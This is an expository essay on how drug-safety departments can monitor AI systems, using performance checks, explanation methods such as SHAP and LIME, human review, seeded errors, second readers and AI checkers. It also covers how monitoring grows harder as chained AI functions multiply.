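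Two of the March answers were about the number 19,997, and both correctly concluded that it is prime. One was brief, while the other went through the possible divisors one by one. A monitoring tool that compared the full texts would have reported a difference, even though the conclusions matched.

A format change could cause the same confusion in drug safety. Suppose a hosted model codes 500 test reports and gets 440 right, or 88%. After an update, it usually writes "The best term is Syncope" instead of just "Syncope", but the company's software accepts only the bare term. Only 60 replies now pass, 53 of them correct, so measured accuracy drops to 11%. A specialist who reads all 500 replies finds the right term in 438 of them, or 88%.

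The company still has a serious problem, because most of its reports now go uncoded. But the model has not lost its ability to code them, so a better prompt or a more tolerant reading program might fix the problem, while retraining or replacing the model would target the wrong cause. The company needs the original replies as well as the scores to find out that the model can still code reports.

### Does adequate monitoring require explanations?

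These examples show how much people can learn from inputs and outputs alone. The opposing view, that monitoring is inadequate without explanations, rests on an argument like this:

1. Adequate monitoring has to warn of failures on new kinds of reports, as well as count failures on familiar ones.
2. Measured performance applies only to the kinds of reports on which someone measured it.
3. Only the model's reasons can show how it will handle other reports.
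4. Explanation methods reveal those reasons.

It is reasonable to demand early warning, since the most important reports may concern a new drug or an unknown reaction. There is also good reason to doubt that measured performance carries over to new settings. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments from both sides, including the objection that a model tested in one hospital may do badly in another in the same city. On that view, drug trials face less of this problem because their results are often said to hold outside the trial.

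One counterargument is that medicine already depends on treatments nobody fully understands. Balendran and colleagues note that the precise mechanisms of some widely prescribed drugs are unknown, or turned out to differ from what researchers first thought. Pharmacovigilance monitors those drugs by their effects on patients. The article on clinical AI quotes a similar argument, that rigorous testing is often more reliable than the theories meant to explain its results.

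Specialists can find out how a model handles new reports without knowing its reasons. When a company launches a drug for teenagers, for example, they can label the first 200 reports and measure the model's performance on them. If performance doesn't carry over from one setting to another, that is also a reason to measure it again in the new one. But labelling takes time, and an explanation might give an earlier warning or suggest which reports to check.

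CIOMS describes an unpublished example in which an explanation helped experts find out why a triage system was missing some serious cases. The drug-safety experts used LIME, which fits a simple, readable model to a complex model's behaviour around one output. LIME showed that the system relied on the drug's name. The missed cases all involved over-the-counter drugs, and the experts concluded that the system had learned to treat such drugs as unlikely to cause serious events. The developers could then choose another model, examine the training data or remove the drug's name from the inputs.

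The experts already knew from checked cases that the system was missing serious reports, and the explanation helped them find the cause. Comparing recall for prescription and over-the-counter drugs would have pointed to the same cause, but only if someone had thought to do it.

CIOMS cites Manfred Hauben's 2022 article *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance: Do we need explainability?* for two further uses of explanations. They can suggest hypotheses about side effects, and they can show developers which changes to a case would reverse the model's output. Both are useful, but neither means that adequate monitoring requires explanations.

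CIOMS advises organisations to consider who needs an explanation and why, and says explainability may not be an appropriate goal for every system. Organisations can compensate for limited explainability by being open about other aspects of the system, validating it with extra care, and using human oversight. Wood (2026), in the trade press, reads CIOMS and regulators as treating explainability as "necessary but insufficient". The CIOMS report clearly supports "insufficient", but it also accepts systems without explanations, which is hard to reconcile with "necessary".

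One of its examples is a language model that marks people's names in case narratives so that staff can remove them. A reviewer who sees a marked name doesn't need to know why the model marked it. But the only full name the model missed in the test set was of Indian origin, and the developers could not inspect the model's reasoning to see whether it was biased. Testing the model on several hundred Indian names would show whether it misses them more often than other names, even if nobody can explain why.

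Performance figures are less helpful when someone has to justify a single decision. *Artificial intelligence–driven risk prediction of polypharmacy in older adults* argues that clinicians can't tell whether a recommendation fits their clinical reasoning unless they know the reasons behind it. Similarly, if a company records a patient's overnight hospital stay as non-serious, she may want to know why, and the system's 90% recall doesn't explain that.

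### Whether explanations reveal the real reasons

Critics also dispute the last step of the argument, that explanation methods reveal a model's reasons. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* sets out their case before arguing against it. They say that post hoc explanations, which a separate method generates after the model has produced its output, only approximate how the model reached that output. Cynthia Rudin goes further, arguing that such explanations must be wrong because a completely faithful one would equal the model and make the model unnecessary.

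Her argument shows that a simpler explanation has to leave something out. It can still be useful, because a monitoring team may want to know only whether the drug's name affects the score. An explanation can be right about that even if it is wrong about much else, and the team can check by changing the name and scoring the report again.

A language model's explanations of its own output need particular caution. CIOMS warns that they are generated text, written without direct access to the model's internal computation. It suggests that organisations may prefer links to the relevant passages in the source document, and should test whether a stated reason is faithful before accepting it into the audit trail. For example, if a model writes that the Lisbon case is serious because of the overnight stay, staff can delete the sentence about the stay from the email and run the model again. If it still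 marks the case as serious and nothing else in the email would justify that, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

### How SHAP divides up a score

Feature attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to an output. A common method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which *Applying machine learning to pharmacovigilance data* introduces as a response to the black-box criticism of machine learning. SHAP starts from the model's average score and adds a report's features one at a time, filling in the features not yet added with values from other reports.

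In an invented example, a triage model uses only two features, the words "hospital" and "overnight":

| Features of the report added so far | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| "hospital" | 0.30 |
| "overnight" | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.80 |

The contribution of a word depends on when the method adds it. If "hospital" comes first, it raises the score by 0.20, and "overnight" then adds 0.50. If "overnight" comes first, it adds 0.10, and "hospital" then adds 0.60. SHAP takes the average over all possible orders:

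- "hospital": (0.20 + 0.60) ÷ 2 = 0.40
- "overnight": (0.50 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.30

Together the two values account for the full 0.70 difference between the average score and this report's score. Ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so for larger models the software often estimates the values from a sample of combinations. The explanation may then vary slightly between runs.

To compare features across many reports, analysts average the absolute SHAP values of each feature. Müller and colleagues use such measures, together with performance indicators, to see how the models on their syringe production line change between two rounds of training. Comparing the measures might show that a machine setting has stopped being important, or that the same five settings are still the most important but in a slightly different order.

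This comparison could have exposed the fault in the triage system that CIOMS describes. If the drug's name had risen from twentieth to second place after an update, someone would have had reason to check the scores of over-the-counter drugs before specialists found any missed cases.

### When importance rankings mislead

A stable ranking doesn't guarantee stable performance. Suppose two versions of a triage model score each report by adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each of two words, and flag reports that score at least 0.5. "Hospital" appears in 10% of reports and "fever" in 20%.

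| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither word | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Effect of "hospital" | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Effect of "fever" | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Average importance of "hospital" | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Average importance of "fever" | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Score with both words | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Each word has the same average importance in versions A and B of the model, because the calculation ignores whether the word raises or lowers the score. But version A flags every report of a patient in hospital with a fever, and version B flags none of them. A chart that showed whether each word raises or lowers the score would reveal the difference.

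Even signed values can miss a fault. If an update lowered every score from version A by 0.15, a report with only "hospital" would drop from 0.60 to 0.45 and the model would no longer flag it. The SHAP values would not change, because they measure differences from the average score, which would also fall by 0.15.

Feature importance rankings can also change when performance does not. Suppose "hospital" and "admitted" always appear together in the reports received so far. One version of the model gives all the weight to "hospital" and the next gives it all to "admitted". Every existing report gets the same score as before, although the most important feature has dropped to zero. But the two versions score the Lisbon email differently, because it mentions the hospital but not the word "admitted". The change in importance was an early warning of this difference, which no performance measurement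 on the existing reports could have detected.

Drift can also change the ranking. If a vaccination campaign raises the share of reports that mention fever from 20% to 50%, the average importance of "fever" in version A rises from 0.064 to 0.10 and overtakes that of "hospital", although nobody has changed the model. To separate the effect of learning from that of drift, analysts therefore have to run both versions on the same reports, as they do when they compare recall.

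SHAP values describe the model, so a high value for a drug's name doesn't show that the drug caused a patient's reaction. Ferreira-da-Silva, Cruz-Correia and Ribeiro (2025) point out in *Beyond black boxes* that most models used in pharmacovigilance are designed to predict rather than explain. Kusnadi and colleagues also want explanations to come with records of the model's updates, decision thresholds and limitations, since an explanation alone doesn't provide this information.

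### A model that people can read

Some critics of post hoc explanations conclude that developers should use models whose workings people can follow directly, according to *To explain or not to explain?*, an article on clinical decision support. CIOMS says such models are not necessarily less accurate.

The Porto Pharmacovigilance Centre in Portugal has used a Bayesian network for causality assessment since 2018. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance*, a review article by Algarvio, Conceição and colleagues (2025), describes the system. The network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, with probabilities that show how each variable depends on others. The variables include the suspected drug, the features of the reaction, and what happened when the patient stopped or restarted the drug. The network estimates how a human expert would grade the case.

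A simplified calculation with invented figures shows why such a model is readable. Suppose experts grade half of all cases Probable and half Possible. The reaction cleared after the patient stopped the drug in 80% of the Probable cases and 40% of the Possible ones. For a new case in which it cleared, the probability of a Probable grade is

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

An assessor can question each of these numbers. She might doubt that the 80% and 40% apply to patients' own reports, which often describe events differently from doctors' reports. If the right figures for those reports were 60% and 50%, the result would be 0.55. She can find the questionable numbers by reading the model, but she needs newly assessed cases to correct them.

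In a case from Porto, a 50-year-old man developed hives on the day he took the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. He stopped the drug, received treatment and recovered. The network gave an 83.15% probability that the expert would grade the case Probable. This is a prediction of the expert's verdict, not the probability that ciprofloxacin caused the hives, so the network may reproduce any bias the expert had.

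Algarvio and colleagues report that assessments now take hours instead of days. They give positive predictive values (precision) of 71.4% for the grade Definitive and 87.3% for Probable. They also state that every error was conservative, with the network choosing the grade just below the expert's. The 71.4% conflicts with that statement because Definitive is the highest grade, so whenever the network wrongly chose it, the expert must have chosen a lower one. The figure would make sense if it were recall, the share of the expert's Definitive cases that the network also graded Definitive.

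"Conservative" is also a debatable description, because a grade that is too low understates the evidence against a drug.

The centre has not updated the network since 2018. The 2021 COVID-19 vaccination campaign brought many more reports, including more from patients and reports on vaccines that were getting intense media attention. Algarvio and colleagues think adding these reports would be valuable. Although the network's structure is easy to read, the published precision figures can't show how well it handles these reports.

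Readable models can also reveal mistakes in the reference labels. CIOMS describes a test of a statistical duplicate detector in which two Norwegian reports got the highest match score. Nobody had labelled them as duplicates, so the match would have counted as a false alarm if judged only against the original labels. The patients' ages and the dates were close but not identical, and the reports used different terms for the reaction. The breakdown of the score showed that both reports listed the same six drug substances, a combination that rarely appears in separate cases. The Norwegian regulator confirmed that two doctors at the same hospital had reported the same incident.

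## Human review as a way of watching the system

People found the Norwegian duplicates because they looked into a result instead of relying on its label. Where staff check AI output as part of their daily work, each correction leaves a record. Counting the corrections should take little extra work, but whether it is an effective way to monitor the system depends on what the staff check and how many errors they notice.

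### Who checks what

CIOMS takes its terms for human oversight from the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision, as when translators check each text from the Portuguese translation assistant. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while people monitor it, usually by checking samples. The regulator whose duplicate detector screens about 8,000 new reports a day plans this kind of oversight. A human in command decides whether to use the system at all, for which tasks, and when staff may override it.

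CIOMS wants some human oversight of every system. If an organisation runs a pharmacovigilance process with no human in or on the loop, it should justify this with a risk assessment.

These roles produce different evidence. A translator in the loop judges every text, but only after seeing the machine's version. An auditor on the loop can judge more independently by working from the original report alone, but covers far fewer reports. The manager in command may see only summary figures, such as the correction rate.

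### What a correction rate measures

If reviewers never change a right answer, the correction rate is the product of two quantities:

corrections per 1,000 reports = errors per 1,000 reports × share of errors that reviewers catch

In a hypothetical example, a coding model makes 50 errors per 1,000 reports at go-live, and reviewers catch and correct 40 of them (80%). A year later, they correct 20 per 1,000 reports.

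| | Errors | Catch rate | Corrections | Errors left in the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At go-live | 50 | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| A year later, if reviewers catch less | 50 | 40% | 20 | 30 |
| A year later, if the model has improved | 25 | 80% | 20 | 5 |

The manager sees the same fall in both cases, but the number of wrong codes reaching the database has either tripled or halved. The same ambiguity arose in the chest X-ray trial of FAMOS, where readers at one hospital site agreed with the product more often over time.

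The translation assistant's reported figure of fewer than one text in ten needing correction is also a correction rate, so it excludes faulty texts that translators missed. If translators corrected 9% of all texts and caught 60% of the faulty ones, then 15% of all texts were faulty.

Unnecessary changes make the number of corrections harder to interpret. If a reviewer replaces "Syncope" with "Loss of consciousness", the count rises, although both codes may be acceptable.

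### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and overlook evidence against it. *Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of this bias, and a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports the results. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including practice in judging AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

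Assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 8 to 20. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors affected scores only in those three cases, the gap there was about 28 points.

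The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so part of the 28-point gap may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment in radiography, avoids this problem by comparing participants' answers before and after they saw the AI's. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). Wrong advice therefore turned some right answers into wrong ones, but the effect was much smaller than the gap in the trial.

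The largest effect comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

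Simple countermeasures have a mixed record. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias in a made-up diagnostic task. But the physicians in Pakistan had far more than a warning and still did worse when the AI's advice was flawed. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, showing the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help either, and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations.

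### Rare errors are easier to miss

In the physicians' trial, 50% of the recommendations under test were wrong, and in the mammogram study, 30% were. A working system should make far fewer errors, which creates another problem for reviewers, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which the share of missed targets rose from 7% to 30% when prevalence fell from 50% to 1%.

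Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which 57 students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. Some students worked mainly on sets in which 10% of the cells were cancerous, and had been told so. On average, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells in those sets.

These students had no AI output to check, and professionals may do better. However, *The message matters*, a study of computer-aided cancer detection, cites research that found the effect in expert mammographers at work. It is still unknown how strongly the effect applies to someone comparing a MedDRA code with an email.

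Reviewers who take longer do not necessarily check better. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and traced most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. In *No stone unturned*, people rotated virtual cubes to look for a T on one of the sides. When targets were rare, they missed more of them but spent no less time searching cubes that had no T. A department that tracks minutes per report could therefore overlook a fall in the share of errors its reviewers catch.

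The effect also makes a real improvement in the model look larger than it is when measured by the correction rate. Suppose an update reduces the coding model's errors from 50 to 10 per 1,000, and reviewers, who now rarely see an error, catch 50% of them instead of 80%. Corrections fall from 40 to 5 per 1,000, or to one-eighth of their previous level, although errors have fallen only to one-fifth.

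### Fluent drafts

CIOMS warns that a language model's false statements can be coherent enough to deceive the people checking them. A summary of the Lisbon case might read, "The patient briefly lost consciousness on day 3 and recovered at home." Nothing in that sentence looks wrong, and a reviewer would have to go back to the email to discover that the patient spent a night in hospital.

In an experiment on how often physicians catch such errors, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or potentially harmful omissions. For each of these four, at least 13 physicians missed the problem, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) gives the range as 13 to 15 and adds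 that 35 to 45% of the erroneous drafts were sent unedited and that 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

Those percentages amount to seven to nine physicians per draft. So four to eight physicians edited each faulty draft but left the error in place. Software that counted every edited draft as a correction would have overstated how often physicians caught the errors.

The experiment doesn't establish that fluency was the cause, because nobody reviewed the same errors in clumsy prose. *Augmentation or erosion* calls the effect of fluent language plausible but found no study that tested it directly. There is better support for a related explanation, reported in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. Checking one code against a short email takes seconds, but checking that a summary of a 40-page hospital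 record omits nothing important means reading all 40 pages.

### Reviewing less as confidence grows

CIOMS suggests that organisations start with a high proportion of human review. They may gradually reduce the frequency, amount or depth of the checks as predefined indicators and experts' examination of samples give them more confidence in the system's routine performance.

There is a strong case for checking a sample of reports instead of all of them. At two minutes per report, checking 10,000 reports a quarter takes about 333 hours, while checking 500 takes about 17. If the system rarely errs, most of the extra time is wasted, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that tired reviewers would miss many of the errors anyway.

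Using the correction rate to decide when to cut review is dangerous because the rate can fall when reviewers miss more errors. If the department planned to cut review once corrections fell below 25 per 1,000, in the example it would do so when the reviewers' catch rate dropped to 40%, just when more errors were getting through.

The reduction also makes later changes harder to see. Suppose the error rate rises from 5% to 7% and reviewers catch every error. If they review 10,000 reports a quarter, they find about 700 errors instead of 500, which is an unmistakable rise. If they review a random sample of 500, they find about 35 instead of 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

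Less thorough review is harder to notice than a drop in the number of reports reviewed. If reviewers start comparing codes with the AI's summary instead of the original email, they still process 10,000 reports, but they can no longer catch errors in the summary.

CIOMS provides for a return to stricter checks. For example, if a model turns out to miss serious cases, staff could review everything it classifies as non-serious until they understand the problem. But someone first has to discover the missed cases, and staff have fewer chances to do so after review has been cut back.

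Radiologists face this choice with chest X-rays. In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) consider letting software report normal images in the UK without a radiologist. The appeal is that it could help with the backlog, since an estimated 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. The practice is not yet legal because UK rules still require a human to sign off each report, although one such product has a European CE mark.

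Hospitals normally check quality with discrepancy audits, which look for disagreements between readings of the same image. Once no radiologist reads the images that the software labels normal, there is no second reading to compare. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists report a random selection of those images. They don't expect incident reports to be enough, because people report few of the problems they have with medical devices. Such reports would help even less in drug safety, since the woman in Lisbon will probably never learn which code her blackout received.

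Nash and colleagues also worry that radiologists who see only abnormal images may gradually change their idea of what normal looks like. The same could happen to safety specialists who read only flagged reports, and their judgements supply the reference labels.

### Seeding known errors

A department can estimate the catch rate by planting errors of its own. Suppose it inserts 50 wrong codes among 1,000 reports without telling the reviewers which ones. They correct 20 of the planted errors, or 40%, and also make 20 genuine corrections. Then

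estimated real errors = genuine corrections ÷ share of planted errors caught = 20 ÷ 0.40 = 50

This distinguishes between the two explanations for the fall in corrections, but the estimate is rough. With only 50 planted errors, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%, which puts the number of real errors between about 37 and 72.

The estimate also depends on the planted errors being as hard to spot as the real ones. If the department plants absurd codes, such as a wrist fracture for a blackout, reviewers might catch 90% of them, and the formula would then give 22 real errors instead of 50. Planting past errors that reviewers are known to have missed would make the estimate too high, because those are harder to spot than average.

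Airports in many countries already do something similar with the Threat Image Projection system, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and afterwards tells the screener that the threat was fictitious. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether such planted targets also make people better at finding real ones in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among L shapes, with a T present in 10% of the 250 ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with feedback, in which a T appeared more often, raised the share of Ts that the students found in the ordinary trials, and false alarms remained rare.

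In a second experiment, the students looked for both Ts and Os. The benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added trials. Planting wrong MedDRA codes might therefore make reviewers better at spotting wrong codes without helping them notice missed hospital stays.

Because planted errors raise vigilance, the measured catch rate applies only while the department keeps planting them about as often. If it plants errors for one week a year, it learns only how well reviewers check during that week. CIOMS mentions simulated errors as a way to combat complacency, but places them in a training environment. Reviewers who know they are in an exercise probably check more carefully than usual.

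When a test plants wrong answers in live cases, the software has to restore the right answer before each case moves on, even if the reviewer accepts the wrong one. Otherwise the test would put false codes into the safety database, and possibly into the model's next training set.

### Second readers

In a blinded second review, another specialist handles the original report without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision. This measures missed errors without adding invented ones to the reports. Suppose a specialist codes 500 of the reports from scratch and finds 15 clear errors that the first reviewer had accepted, or 30 per 1,000. Adding the 20 corrections gives 50 errors per 1,000 and a catch rate of 40%. Because of sampling error, the true rate of accepted errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 49 per 1,000.

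The method takes as much effort per report as doing the work by hand. It also suits clear-cut tasks better than causality assessment, where physicians often disagree.

Reviewers can also write down their own answer before they see the AI's. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision. If a reviewer changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's output, that is direct evidence of automation bias. But reviewers who must answer first will read the report more closely than those who only click "accept", so these records can't show how carefully reviewers normally check.

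More reviewers don't necessarily catch more errors. If three people check each report independently, each with catch rate *c*, a majority vote catches

3c² − 2c³

If three reviewers each catch 80% of errors, a majority vote catches about 90%. If each catches only 40%, the majority catches 35%, fewer than one reviewer alone. Epping and colleagues found this pattern in the students' data, where at 10% prevalence a majority of seven missed more cancerous cells than a single student did on average. Rechecking a case whenever any reviewer objects would raise the catch rate from one reviewer's 40% to 78%, but it would also produce more false alarms. In practice the gain would be smaller, because reviewers tend to overlook the same errors.

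### Auditing what the system did not flag

The random audit that Nash and colleagues propose resembles the earlier sample of unflagged triage reports. It avoids the partial-checking bias, but specialists must look for something rare, since only 100 of the 8,500 unflagged reports, or 1.2%, were serious. If auditors overlooked 30% of serious cases, as people did at 1% prevalence in Wolfe's experiment, the department would estimate about 70 missed cases instead of 100, and recall would appear to be 93% rather than 90%.

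Mixing the unflagged reports being audited with flagged ones could help. If specialists receive 500 of each in random order, with the flags hidden, about 306 of the 1,000 reports will be serious, so the specialists will no longer expect almost every report to be harmless.

A field experiment by Epping and colleagues supports the idea. On a commercial labelling platform, 290 people judged blood cells, of which 20% were cancerous. One-third of the images came from a separate set with known answers, and people received immediate feedback on these. When half of these known images were cancerous instead of 20%, people missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the other images.

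They also raised more false alarms, and a few of those would distort an audit estimate based on about six real cases. A second specialist should therefore confirm each verdict that an unflagged report is serious.

### A second AI as checker

CIOMS also suggests running an independent model in parallel with the main system, as part of what it calls AI-assisted human oversight. People then concentrate on the reports where the two give different results.

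Suppose the coding model again makes 50 errors per 1,000 reports. The checker disagrees with it on 30 of those errors and on 40 of the 950 correct codes, so reviewers read 70 reports instead of 1,000. The low-prevalence effect should also be weaker, because 43% of the codes they see are wrong rather than 5%. If they catch 90% of the 30 errors, they make 27 corrections, more than the 20 that inattentive reviewers made by checking everything.

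The other 20 errors never reach a reviewer because both models chose the same wrong code, which can happen when models are trained on similar data. An update that brought the main model closer to the checker could reduce disagreements without making either model more accurate. To estimate how many errors the models share, specialists still have to code a random sample of the 930 reports on which the models agree, without seeing the models' code.

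## Why monitoring gets harder as AI features are added

An AI checker is one more function that someone has to monitor, and departments add functions for many other reasons. Suppose a department goes live with triage alone, then adds translation, data extraction, MedDRA coding, case summaries and others until it has twenty AI functions. One of them might screen the literature. Glaser, Raghu and colleagues report in *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications* that language models with custom prompts can reduce manual review in this task.

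Twenty AI functions need more than twenty times as much monitoring as one, because the functions pass work to each other, share models and data, and depend on the same few specialists.

### Errors passed down a chain

Five of the functions handle each report in turn. If each is right for 97% of reports and their errors are independent, the share of reports without any error is

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.86

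About 141 in every 1,000 reports therefore contain at least one error, although no function's own accuracy is below 97%.

If all five functions slip from 97% to 95%, the share of error-free reports drops from 86% to 77%. By the sample-size formula used earlier for recall, detecting the drop in individual functions takes about 1,500 labelled reports per period for each function. Detecting the drop in error-free reports takes only about 320 per period, if specialists check each one from the original email to the summary. However, this check probably wouldn't show which function caused the decline.

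Real errors are rarely independent. If all five functions failed on the same badly written reports, 97% of reports would be free of errors. One function's error can also cause another's. Suppose a translation from Portuguese turns "I blacked out" into "I felt faint", and the event is then coded as dizziness. A specialist who checks the code against the English text will mark it as right, but one who reads the Portuguese will mark it as wrong. Naveed and colleagues warn that errors in data preparation can spread unnoticed into models that otherwise work well.

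Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured how hard errors are to detect as they move along a chain, using financial reports. One language-model agent extracted figures from company filings, a second calculated changes and ratios, a third wrote a report, and a fourth reviewed it for internal consistency. After the first step, the researchers falsified 346 figures. They then looked for the false figures at each stage in two ways:

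| Text examined | Found by GPT-4o without the sources | Found by software that had the correct figures |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Written report | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Report after review | 50.9% | 67.1% |

In a second experiment, software checks after every step left 16.2% of the false figures in the final report. With a single check at the end, 58.4% remained, and with no check, 60.7%. The final check could only detect errors, not correct them, and a person who received its warnings could have fixed many. Singh and Pawar therefore go too far when they conclude that the timing of human verification matters more than whether it happens.

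There is still a good case for checking early, because the first check alone caught 75.4% of the false figures and all three together caught 76.9%. In drug safety, too, a missing hospital stay is easier to notice in a short list of extracted facts than in a polished summary several steps later.

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) also reports that most of the failures a chain could not recover from began at its first step, where one model plans the work for the others. The error rate at that step depended heavily on the task. GPT-4o introduced errors in about 11% of its plans on one set of questions and 40% on another.

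### An update in one function and a decline in another

The number of pairs among *n* functions is n(n − 1) ÷ 2, so it rises from 10 with five functions to 190 with twenty. In many pairs, neither function affects the other. Literature screening, for example, has little influence on how the department translates emails. But if all twenty functions worked in sequence, an update to any of them could change the inputs of every later one, so all 190 pairs would matter.

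Suppose the supplier of the translation function releases a new version in the same month that the department retrains its triage model. Triage recall depends on the combination:

| | Old triage model | New triage model |
|---|---|---|
| Old translation | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| New translation | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The translation update and the triage update each look harmless when tested with the old version of the other function, but together they lower recall by six points. The old translation used "admitted" for almost every hospital stay, and the retrained triage model relies on that word. The new translation often uses "kept in" or "stayed" instead.

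As with the AI on the online form, the department would mistake the effect of a new translation function for drift if it had only a frozen comparator for triage. It would also need the old translation function to find the real cause.

Two functions with two versions each can be combined in four ways, five functions in 32 ways and twenty in more than a million. Investigators can't test every combination, so they would probably restore one old version at a time. That works in the example, because restoring either old version brings recall back to at least 0.90. It fails if either of two updates would cause the same loss on its own, because undoing one leaves the other in place.

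Correctly repairing one part of the system can cause errors in another. Suppose the extraction function reads European dates in the American order, turning 3 April into 4 March, and the department adds a rule that swaps the day and month back. When the supplier later fixes the extraction function, the department's rule will start turning correctly read dates into wrong ones.

Software engineers use the term technical debt for the extra work that such quick fixes cause later. In 2015, engineers at Google warned that machine learning adds hidden forms of it, because models depend on data and on each other in ways that the program code doesn't show. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) gives an example from Twitter, where many services handled data about the same user and each performed a single operation. This made the system easy to extend but made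 it hard to find out which service stored which data and in what form. A case report that passes through twenty functions can be just as hard to trace.

More recent reviews suggest that the problem persists. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers' knowledge of how models depend on each other is often scattered across chat messages, outdated documents and individual memories. None of the 94 sources reviewed by Naveed and colleagues covered monitoring of an entire production system, which limits end-to-end fault tracing.

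### More alarms

The department runs four monthly checks on each function, such as the flagging rate and the distance between current inputs and those at go-live. Each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. With one function, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month is about 4%. With twenty functions and 80 independent checks, it is

1 − 0.99⁸⁰ = 0.55

The department can expect nearly ten false alarms a year instead of one every two years. If several checks depend on the same data, false alarms tend to cluster, so the chance of at least one in a given month is lower, but the yearly average is the same. A real fault in translation could also set off a dozen alarms in different functions, and staff might investigate each one separately before finding the shared cause.

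As with the CUSUM chart, stricter limits would delay real alarms. To bring the monthly chance of any false alarm across all 80 checks back to 4%, the department would have to cut each check's false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.05%. For a fault that shifts one measure by two standard deviations, the stricter limit would increase the average time to detection from about three months to about ten, if the monthly values are independent and follow a bell curve.

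Someone also has to work out what caused each alarm. Leest and colleagues describe an online shop where page visits by younger users suddenly drop. The cause could be a marketing campaign aimed at older customers, a competitor's sale, or a change in the data format. Only the competitor's sale requires retraining the model. The format change requires a repair, and the campaign requires no action.

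A drug-safety department might see a similar drop in reports about teenagers. A school vaccination campaign may have ended, or an update may have stopped the extraction function from reading ages. Staff could quickly tell which had happened if they had a calendar of campaigns and product launches, and a shared record of updates to every function.

CIOMS uses the phrase "human on many loops" for people who oversee several AI models at once. If each alarm takes two days to investigate, ten false alarms a year take four working weeks. Leest and colleagues warn that poorly chosen limits can cause alert fatigue by producing too many alarms, and a tired investigator may dismiss a real one.

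### More labels for the same specialists

At first, the department needed reference labels only for triage of English reports about medicines. It now has twenty functions, five languages and three product groups, which make 300 combinations. With 100 labelled reports per combination for each new version, and two new versions of every function a year, specialists have to label 60,000 reports a year. At two minutes each, this takes 2,000 hours, more than a full-time job. Under the same rules, the original function would have needed less than seven hours of labelling a year, so the work has grown 300-fold while the number of functions has grown 20-fold.

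Even so, 100 reports would measure an accuracy of 90% only to within about six percentage points.

The department can avoid some of this work. A specialist who reviews one report from the original email to the summary produces labels for five functions at once, and a duplicate detector that compares only coded data may not need separate tests for each language. But other savings disappear when functions are connected. CIOMS advises organisations to direct human oversight at whatever has changed in a system. A new translation model affects the inputs of every later function, so specialists may have to test them all again.

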